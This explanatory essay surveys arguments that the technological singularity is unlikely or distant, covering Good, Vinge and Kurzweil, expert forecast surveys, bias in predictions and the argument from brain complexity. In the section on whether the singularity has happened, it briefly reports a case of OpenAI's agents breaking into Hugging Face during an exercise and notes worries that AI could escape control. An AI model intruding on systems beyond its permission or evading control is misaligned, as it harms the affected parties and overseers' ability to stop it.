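# Arguments that the technological singularity is unlikely or far off, and how they fare against the evidence

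## What is the technological singularity, and what do its sceptics deny?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines that can improve machines drive progress beyond human prediction or control. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a place where a function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. The word is a metaphor when applied to human history, and writers have used it for quite different events. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of believers and sceptics, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

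Human-level machine intelligence is a system that does most intellectual work about as well as people do. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work; Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, gives much the same definition. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each gain comes faster than the last. For example, if the first machine needed twelve months to design its successor, the successor needed six, the next one needed three, and the halving never stopped, the endless series of generations would fit within two years. If every generation took twelve months, AI would keep improving, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

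### From Good to Kurzweil

The idea that progress is accelerating towards some limit is older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams, as Fisher and Severini recount, extrapolated from the doubling of coal output, and by 1909 he expected the curve of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. Neither man's argument depended on machines that design machines.

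Irving John Good, a British mathematician, supplied that part. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The version that later writers quote, and mostly date to 1965, comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument only concerns what happens once such a machine exists. The argument doesn't establish how much better each new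 machine would be or how long it would take to design, and an "explosion" depends on both.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed. He saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, intelligent computer networks, close coupling of people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because people's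 existing models of the future would stop working once something more intelligent than people was setting the pace.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Estimates of the gap between the largest computers of 1992 and a human brain ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. If the highest estimates were right, he thought, engineers might fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever "wake up". The levelling off matters more here than the size of the gap, because a large gap alone would only cause a delay. A factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, which take 33 years at one doubling a year and 66 at one every two years.

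The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his argument on the trend in computing power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate was itself rising. Kurzweil granted that progress in any single technology levels off, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he claimed that another technology takes over each time, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. If computing power per dollar doubled every year from 2005 to 2045, it would grow about a trillionfold.

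In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used the curve to date the steps towards the singularity. Supercomputers would match the brain's hardware by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Brain scanning would yield working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine's conversation from a person's. Machines would then improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow, and Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045. He stated explicitly that growth rates stay finite and only look vertical from the present. He also expected people to merge with the machines, whereas Good pictured them being left behind.

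In 2024 Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping his 2045 date for the singularity, and that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. In a newspaper interview from the same period, quoted by ZME Science, he explained that his 2029 prediction meant AI as good as the most skilled humans in a given field, in most respects, though he allowed a few more years for things like Oscar-winning screenplays. The chatbots that made the 2029 date look plausible learned mainly from human-written text rather than from brain scans, so if the prediction comes true, it will not be by the route he expected.

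### A chain of four claims

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a philosopher's attempt to set out a responsible scepticism, breaks the current form of the hypothesis into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. With the arrival of human-level machines split off as a claim of its own, there are four:

1. Arrival: human-level machine intelligence comes soon.
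2. Acceleration: it then improves itself at an accelerating rate.
3. Height: the acceleration runs far past human ability before it levels off.
4. Transformation: the world changes quickly as a result.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and a co-author have in mind a century of technological progress in a few years.

A sceptic needs to reject only one of the four claims. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 41 per cent chance that all four are true. But a sceptic who rejects one claim can still accept the others, and rejecting different claims leads to very different futures.

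A person could expect human-level machines as late as 2150 and still expect an intelligence explosion the year after. The philosopher Margaret Boden's complaint concerns the first step, reaching human-level machines. Fisher and Severini report her view that writers on the singularity have misunderstood how many obstacles lie between present AI and anything like general intelligence.

Machines could also take over AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress might continue at the old pace, or speed up once and then hold steady, because the problems get harder as the researchers get better. According to Williams, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that models from the AI company Anthropic had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably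 due to AI itself. Believers in an explosion would expect to see this early on, but so would sceptics who expect a single speed-up. A second doubling of the pace, arriving sooner than the first, would be much harder for those sceptics to explain.

Theodore Modis, some of whose data Kurzweil used, argues that machine intelligence will hit an early ceiling. He holds that anything growing under competition follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. AI systems might improve one another rapidly for two years, then stall slightly above the best human experts. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the flattening takes. This is a fair reply, because the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to where the top is. Modis fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, though he called the exercise notional.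 Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising. Nearly everyone accepts that machine intelligence has a ceiling, but curve-fitting has not settled whether it lies near human ability or far above it.

The last case is a superhuman system in a slowly changing economy. A machine might design better drugs than any chemist alive, but trials would still last as long as patients take to respond, regulators would still want to read the results, and hospitals would still buy on annual budgets. Economists in Fisher and Severini's survey argue more generally that slow sectors hold back those that depend on them.

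The later links in the chain may also not depend on the earlier ones. The people Williams describes expect the feedback to start once AI does most of the work of building AI, which takes less than all-round human ability. A system could start it without being able to write a good novel. Transformation might not need superintelligence either, if enough human-level systems were working cheaply and around the clock. Vinge thought this second outcome would fall short of a singularity and would bring a glut of technical advances that nobody properly absorbed.

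### Never, not for centuries, not for decades, gradually

The boldest sceptical position is that the singularity will never happen, and it is the least common among people who study current systems. Fisher and Severini trace it to philosophers of mind such as John Searle and Colin McGinn, who argued from the 1980s that non-biological intelligence was impossible, or that nobody understood consciousness well enough to build it. Even if they are right that a computer understands nothing, that would not refute Good's argument, which requires a machine that designs better machines, whether or not it understands its designs. Vinge's biological route would also remain possible.

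Sceptics who say the singularity is centuries away mostly mean particular versions of it, such as Kurzweil's merger of brains with computers. Saying the same of human-level AI is a strong claim, because it means that many generations of researchers will fail whatever methods they try.

Whether "not for decades" is a sceptical claim depends on when somebody said it. In 2005, enthusiasts expected a singularity in about forty years. That date, 2045, now looks late compared with the forecasts of the people in Williams's essay, who expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years.

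The claim that change will be gradual describes how it will unfold but leaves open when. Williams takes a similar view. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and transformation more drawn out than believers expect, and that none of them is an argument against the direction of change. If he is right, a sceptic of this kind has reason to expect more time, but not to expect the world to stay roughly as it is.

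Fisher and Severini also describe "strong" sceptics, who hold that nobody can make meaningful long-range forecasts of technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. No missed deadline can refute this view, because it sets no date. But it offers little reassurance, since it also implies that nobody can rule out a singularity.

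### Has it already happened?

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk had said the same in January and made similar remarks as far back as 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, no executive had defined the term, and he went through the available definitions.

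If the singularity means technology beyond human control, Marcus says it has not happened, because people can still switch the systems off. He discounts the recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because a human launched the exercise, OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place, and a physical firewall would have prevented it. This is his weakest verdict, since he concedes in the same passage that AI is poorly controlled and that greed keeps companies from stopping. The answer therefore depends on whether "control" means being able to stop or actually stopping. If the singularity means people merging with machines, the definition that TIME took from Kurzweil, it plainly has not happened, and Marcus thinks it may take many decades or even centuries. If it means that nobody can predict the future any more, he doubts that too, but his support is little more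 than another critic's list of things AI cannot do.

Marcus's case is strongest when judged by Good's definition, which requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. About eighteen months earlier, he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, the reviewer of Bostrom's book, over ten feats that a machine as good as the best humans should manage. By Marcus's count, current AI can do two at most. He is scoring his own bet, but a machine that met Good's definition should manage all ten easily. He also points to employers who cut staff on the promise of AI and are now hiring again, though this is better evidence of how much AI has transformed work than of how intelligent it is.

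Whether a singularity happens in a given year can depend on the definition. The METR assessment supports an executive who means only that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but not one who means Good's ultraintelligent machine. The vagueness can help sceptics too. Kurzweil complained in 2005 that critics treat whatever AI still fails at as something only humans will ever do. Marcus allows that superintelligence may come, though most likely not this decade, and that it could escape control if safety work does not improve. But he doubts that there will be a single moment later generations can point to as the singularity.

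The table matches the main families of sceptical argument to the link each one attacks.

| Sceptical argument | Link under attack | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is too complex to build or to improve quickly | Arrival, acceleration | Never, or much later |
| Machines inherit the weaknesses of the people who make them | Height | A ceiling near human ability |
| Finance draws away the talent that AI research needs | Arrival | A later date |
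| Each research advance costs more effort than the last | Acceleration | A steady climb |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of the economy | Transformation | Superhuman machines, ordinary growth |
| Firms and households adopt new technology slowly | Transformation | Gradual change |
| Money, electricity or political permission runs out | Arrival, acceleration | Delay, or a halt |

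## Who said that machine intelligence was decades or centuries away, and how have the forecasts fared?

In January 2012 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that AI matching human intelligence was "centuries away". He argued mostly from how complex and poorly understood the brain is. Neuroscientists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system but still did not know how the worm "thinks", and a human mind is billions of times more complex. He added that nobody knew how to program a machine to have conscious thoughts, because nobody knew how the brain produces them. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had made a similar argument from complexity a few months earlier.

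Shermer assumes that engineers must understand a brain before they can match what it does. The language models that later surprised people learned from text, without anyone first having to explain how a roundworm's brain works. This doesn't refute his date, which nobody could confirm before the 2200s, but it removes much of his reason for it. In Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, a podcast episode with the writer Robert Wright, he still raises doubts about whether an AI understands what it says and whether it could be conscious. Like Searle's objection, these doubts don't show a limit on what a machine can do, so they don't support a late date.

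In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared human-level AI to the great unsolved problems of mathematics. Researchers can state such a problem clearly and still have no idea how far away the solution is, so they learn to work on easier questions that somebody has to answer first. He thought such a distant goal might also turn out to be the wrong one as researchers got closer to it. He had worked in AI himself, including on Cornell's robot football team, where he learned much more about making robots pass a ball than about intelligence. Apart from the difficulty, he noted that other people were already worrying about the singularity and that civilisation might destroy itself first. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", with obvious room for surprises. He wasn't convinced that a singularity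 would come even by 2300.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before. He accepted that people who don't know how to build something can't say that it is close either.

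Aaronson, who by then had taken a two-year position at OpenAI, conceded the point in *On being wrong about AI* (2023). He recalled telling Yudkowsky on a 2009 podcast that human-level AI could plausibly take thousands of years. He had thought of this as radical uncertainty, but in practice he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, never from those who predicted that things would stay roughly the same. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described a similar change of mind in a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He said researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries", but now it might be a few years away.

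In partial defence, Aaronson points out that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a key to intelligence, and nobody did. Progress came from making neural networks bigger, which neither man foresaw. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had argued in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that people are fairly good at forecasting progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, and bad at forecasting progress that depends on new insights. Aaronson assumed that AI needed the kind of insights that mathematicians wait centuries for, but much of the progress came from grind.

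He regrets giving so little weight to the near dates. His retraction doesn't mean his forecast had failed, because human-level AI had not arrived in 2023 and he had only ever called thousands of years plausible.

### Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2013

Alexander Kruel, who blogged as XiXiDu, asked scientists for years and probabilities, which are easier to check than "centuries". *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews and the final questions. An early version asked by what year respondents would give a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called "human-level intelligence" a largely meaningless phrase. Kruel then asked about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming",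 and added an assumption of "beneficial political and economic development". The final version inserted "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" after "humans".

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, answered the early version of the question but used his own target. He gave the years by which AI would "perform around 80% of these jobs as well or better than humans", where "these jobs" means the many jobs that people do. The others in the table answered the question about science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The last column shows the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 that each person's dates imply.

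| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Implied chance by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Over 90% |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | About 50% |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 10–50% |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | 10–50% |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | 10–50% |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | 10–50% |
| Nils Nilsson (80% of jobs) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Under 10% |
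| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Under 10% |

The forecast by Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College who wanted AI to stay close to the design of the human mind, was clearly wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI was completing about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, though the share reached 26 per cent by August. A system as good as people at engineering and programming would have been doing far more than 1 per cent. One outcome can't show that Anderson's even odds for 2026 were wrong, just as a single coin toss can't show that a coin is unfair.

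Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, and Nilsson have the best scores so far, but their lead is provisional, because anyone who says that an event is far off scores well every year until it happens. A common way to score a probability is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. For arrival by 2025, Loosemore scores 0.81 and Korb at most 0.01. If the machine arrives in 2034, however, Korb would score at least 0.81 for arrival by 2035, and Loosemore at most 0.01. Nilsson gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2030, and an arrival in 2031 would count against his forecast but wouldn't refute it.

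Several of Kruel's respondents refused to give years for the percentages. John Tromp, who studies the combinatorics of the board game Go, expected computers to be proficient only at "well-defined and specialized tasks" in his lifetime, which he put at roughly another forty years. He thought science required too much real-world understanding and social interaction for them to succeed at it. The claim about specialised tasks has already failed on any ordinary reading, since one language model can now draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem. The claim about science remains open until the early 2050s, although a sufficiently good machine scientist could refute it sooner. Tromp had some track record as a forecaster. In late 2010 he won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a computer at Go, but just over a year later he lost a match to a stronger program.

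Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, said that jokes about the stupidity of machines would not become outdated for at least eighty more years, which means the 2090s at the earliest, but nobody could say how to tell when a joke is outdated. He also predicted that people would never acknowledge a machine's victory, because they would decide that whatever it had mastered wasn't worthy of humans. Anderson's optimistic forecast is also hard to check. She gave a 90 per cent chance that a program would "truly Understand" language as well as a fourteen-year-old by 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and people still disagree about whether it understands anything.

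A forecaster's reasons can sometimes be tested long before the forecast date. Michael Dyer, who worked on how computers process language, thought Kurzweil's date was at least fifty years too early, which means about 2100 or later. His evidence was that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not read a child's story and answer questions about what the characters wanted and why they acted as they did. Language models now answer such questions easily. Dyer believed that humans became dominant because they could understand language, so by his own account the hardest obstacle was among the first that machines overcame.

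Optimists had been making wrong forecasts for much longer than Kruel's respondents had. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions in their collection whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when funding and interest collapsed. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, the six predictions made before 1980 probably had shorter timelines than later ones. But six public statements are a poor guide to what a whole profession thought. About ten times as many people answered Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s, and most seem to have expected, correctly, that there would be no human-level AI by 2014.

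### What the systems of 2026 can and cannot do

The measure that best fits Kruel's question is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. An automated research system has also generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, which has a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference.

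These measurements have limits. METR, which publishes the best-known series of time horizons, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. A horizon at a 50 per cent success rate also means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for most engineering jobs. Fixed benchmarks cannot distinguish between the leading models once they all score near the maximum, and a high score on short questions with known answers is weak evidence that a model can do work that lasts for weeks.

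Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a forty-step job without error about 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, its success rate would be 67 per cent. Small gains in reliability therefore let a system finish much longer jobs, which is one reason horizons can grow quickly. Systems that correct their own errors do better than these figures.

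Sceptics who set a high bar can still say that nothing like human-level machine intelligence exists. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a sceptical essay, requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to learn from as few examples as a person needs and to be at least as reliable, so if people get a task right 99.999 per cent of the time, the machine must too. No current system comes close. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll that used a looser definition, though its sample of 103 AI researchers is far too small to represent the field. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and 22.3 per cent said that it was already here. Yet 52.4 per cent of all respondents thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental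 breakthrough.

### What the surveys give

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the longest series of expert surveys. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fourth round, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round by Portfolio, is the source of the dates below for 2016 and 2024, and of the dates for every task in between.

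| Survey year | 50% date, every task | Years away | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' expected wait shrank by 27 years, eight because time passed and nineteen because they moved their central date earlier. The largest move came between 2022 and 2023, around ChatGPT's first year. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that nobody foresaw the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom AI Impacts asked in 2016. Later respondents seem to think even those experts' central date was too late.

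The last column shows how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asked some researchers when every occupation would be fully automatable. Their 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 that much the same experts gave for tasks. An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks that the different definitions and framings explain part of it. Quoting only 2042 as the experts' view leaves out their much later answer to a closely related question.

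Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the organisation thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published. The researchers' nearer-term forecasts are easier to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, so these dates look cautious.

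Expert forecasts haven't always moved towards earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey paper that also reviews older surveys, found that most group forecasts once fell between 2035 and 2050, but shifted to between 2040 and 2070 after 2016. The public expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than experts did. Americans in a survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* put the chance of it arriving by 2026 at 50 per cent. In Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), AI and robotics experts gave dates several decades later than readers of a news article did. GovAI gives the medians as 2061 for the AI experts and 2039 for the readers. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents gave 2042, only three years later than the readers.

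The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, LEAP, gave a later date in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. People often leave out that condition when they repeat the date. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent, half of 80, and their unconditional 50 per cent date would be after 2050. Kruel's questions also had conditions, and Korb complained that the assumptions were unrealistic because there would be disruptions.

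The institute also defined AGI strictly, requiring it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and the researchers it surveyed still gave an earlier date. So the definition can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of experts and the form of the question must matter too. The panel's forecast is also harder to interpret because it concerns the panel's own future opinion. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* noticed something similar in a question about scenarios for 2030, where respondents estimate what share of panellists will choose each scenario, and readers can mistake the answers for plain probabilities.

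Even if AGI is far off, AI could have major effects before it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median LEAP expert expects AI to rank with a "technology of the century" by 2040, ten years before the panel's conditional date for AGI.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. For the first "general AI system", which must pass a harder set of tests, forecasters gave October 2032. The move to later dates slightly supports the sceptics, because the models were improving at the time. Both Metaculus dates are still at least nine years earlier than the AI Impacts researchers' date of 2042. The definitions differ, and anyone can join Metaculus, so neither group's forecast can be used to correct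 the other's.

### Are the forecasters biased?

Shermer also wrote that he grew suspicious whenever a prophet put the biggest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime, and that he wished a futurist would for once predict it for the year 2525 or 7510. The idea that forecasters favor dates within their own lifetimes is called the Maes-Garreau law. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. She found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

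Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on predictions of human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of 95 dated predictions, and they compared each of those predicted dates with the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17 per cent would fall in that ten-year window, so 22 per cent is very weak support for a law. Sotala also did a count using only each person's earliest prediction and assuming that people live to eighty. In that count, 19 of 46 people expected AI within their own lifetime. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017).

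The law may still hold for predictions about uploading, the kind that Maes collected. Uploading might save a person from death, while human-level AI by itself would not, so predictions about uploading are more open to wishful thinking. Kurzweil is the obvious person to suspect of it. According to Aaronson, he takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living to see the singularity. He will be about 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for it. That is an odd date to choose if he wants the event to fall comfortably within an ordinary lifetime, but less odd if he expects medicine to keep him alive.

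Armstrong and Sotala did find that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which is close enough to matter but too far away to check soon. The non-expert predictions looked much the same, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column. They thought the column recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Kurzweil and Good, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

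Armstrong then compared the groups properly. Among people working on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, against 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everybody else. So the clustering survives for most groups, but the data are sparse and the pattern is hard to interpret. The 2024 AI Impacts date was 18 years away, inside the suspicious range, but the same series started at 45 years in 2016, so the researchers surveyed have not always said "about twenty years".

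Selection may distort the record more than wishful thinking does. People who believe that AI is achievable are more likely to go into the field, and AI Impacts estimates that this makes experts' dates decades too early. Bold predictions also get more publicity, and AI Impacts (2015) found that public statements give dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys do. Correcting for these biases would favour the sceptics. The AI Impacts survey may err in the other direction because it has too few company researchers, who know the newest systems best but also have the most money at stake.

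John Horgan, a science journalist who debated Kurzweil in 2008 and treated the singularity as a joke, has become more worried about that money. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025) he writes that he now takes the idea seriously because of ChatGPT and the company leaders' closeness to President Trump. He thinks they want wealth, power and longer lives, and that talk of superintelligence helps them get public support. An executive who needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has a reason to say that superintelligence is close.

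In March 2025, according to *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by that September at the latest. It wasn't. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company merged, a figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Amodei's forecast was too early, as his interests would suggest, but at his own company it was off by at most fourteen months. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show how much of the world's code AI writes.

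A motive is a reason to check a forecast and to give less weight to the forecaster's word, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. The argument would also apply to the sceptics, since Aaronson admitted in 2008 that his emotions coloured his pessimism as much as Kurzweil's coloured his optimism. A better test is whether people without the motive have also come to expect machine intelligence sooner. Aaronson changed his mind before he joined OpenAI. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, most of whom probably don't work at the leading companies, brought their date forward by nineteen years. Jacob Coxon insisted when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and by then he had less reason to promote the company.

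## Is intelligence too complex to build or to improve quickly?

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known version of the argument from complexity in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the article into premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a working duplicate of a brain, or a design made from scratch that does the same job. Allen and Greaves argue that none of these will be ready by 2045, so human-level AI won't be either.

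The argument depends mostly on what Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They accept that this must end eventually, because a brain is finite, but they don't expect it to end soon. They think the brake also slows the other two routes, scanning a brain and designing a mind from scratch, because a scan is no use without knowing how the scanned parts behave, and designers still have to work out what thinking involves.

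Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, arguing that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that produces it. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 750 million bytes. He estimated that this could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, half of them for the brain. Some commercial programs are longer. He said the brain looks complicated because it repeats a modest number of patterns many times. His argument limits how long a description of the brain has to be, but it doesn't show that anyone can find that description quickly, since nobody can find even a 32-byte encryption key by searching.

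In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that builders don't need to understand what they build, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but scanning played no part. Engineers instead trained large neural networks on text, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time to make the networks better at predicting the next word. The resulting systems do many kinds of intellectual work, so such work doesn't require a theory of the brain.

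Neuroscience didn't catch up in the meantime. *Why don't we understand the brain*, from the institute that Allen founded to study the brain, still describes scientists as "in the dark about how it works". In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, a neuroscientist worries about a future of "big data and small comprehension". Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right about brain science, but they were wrong to think that AI would have to wait for it or would run into the same difficulty by another route. AI Impacts had already complained that they gave too little evidence about the speed of progress to support a claim about a particular date. Human-level AI may still not arrive by 2045, but the complexity of the brain is no longer a good reason to expect that.

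The complexity brake still matters for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam, a novelist who also taught at Singularity University, describes an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he says a cat has, that ran 600 times slower than real time. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough for a human brain by 2035 to 2040. Mapping the brain's wiring is harder. The best scanners that leave the brain intact can't resolve anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and the method that shows single connections requires cutting the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick. The simulation also left out the receptors that drugs and neurotransmitters act on, and the glial cells, which outnumber neurons and contribute to thought. Naam believes uploading is possible, but he notes that below almost any level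 of detail there is another that might matter, and that nobody will know until somebody tries. This is a reason to expect Kurzweil's merger of people and machines much later than human-level AI.

### Does a mind need our evolutionary history?

Peter Bentley, one of the scientists Kruel interviewed, argues that a brain like ours needs an evolutionary history like ours. He reasons that human abilities are solutions to problems our ancestors faced over hundreds of millions of years, and that a machine that never faced those problems won't have those abilities. Since nobody can rerun that history for a machine, he concludes, nobody will build a mind like ours.

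The second step is the doubtful one, because it assumes that only one process can produce a given ability. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without flapping their wings. The computer scientist Michael Jordan makes a similar point in Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* when he notes that civil engineering didn't develop from attempts to create artificial bricklayers. Bentley's argument also leaves out a short cut that language models had. Human writing records much of what evolved minds have worked out, and a network trained on it can learn the results without repeating the process that produced them.

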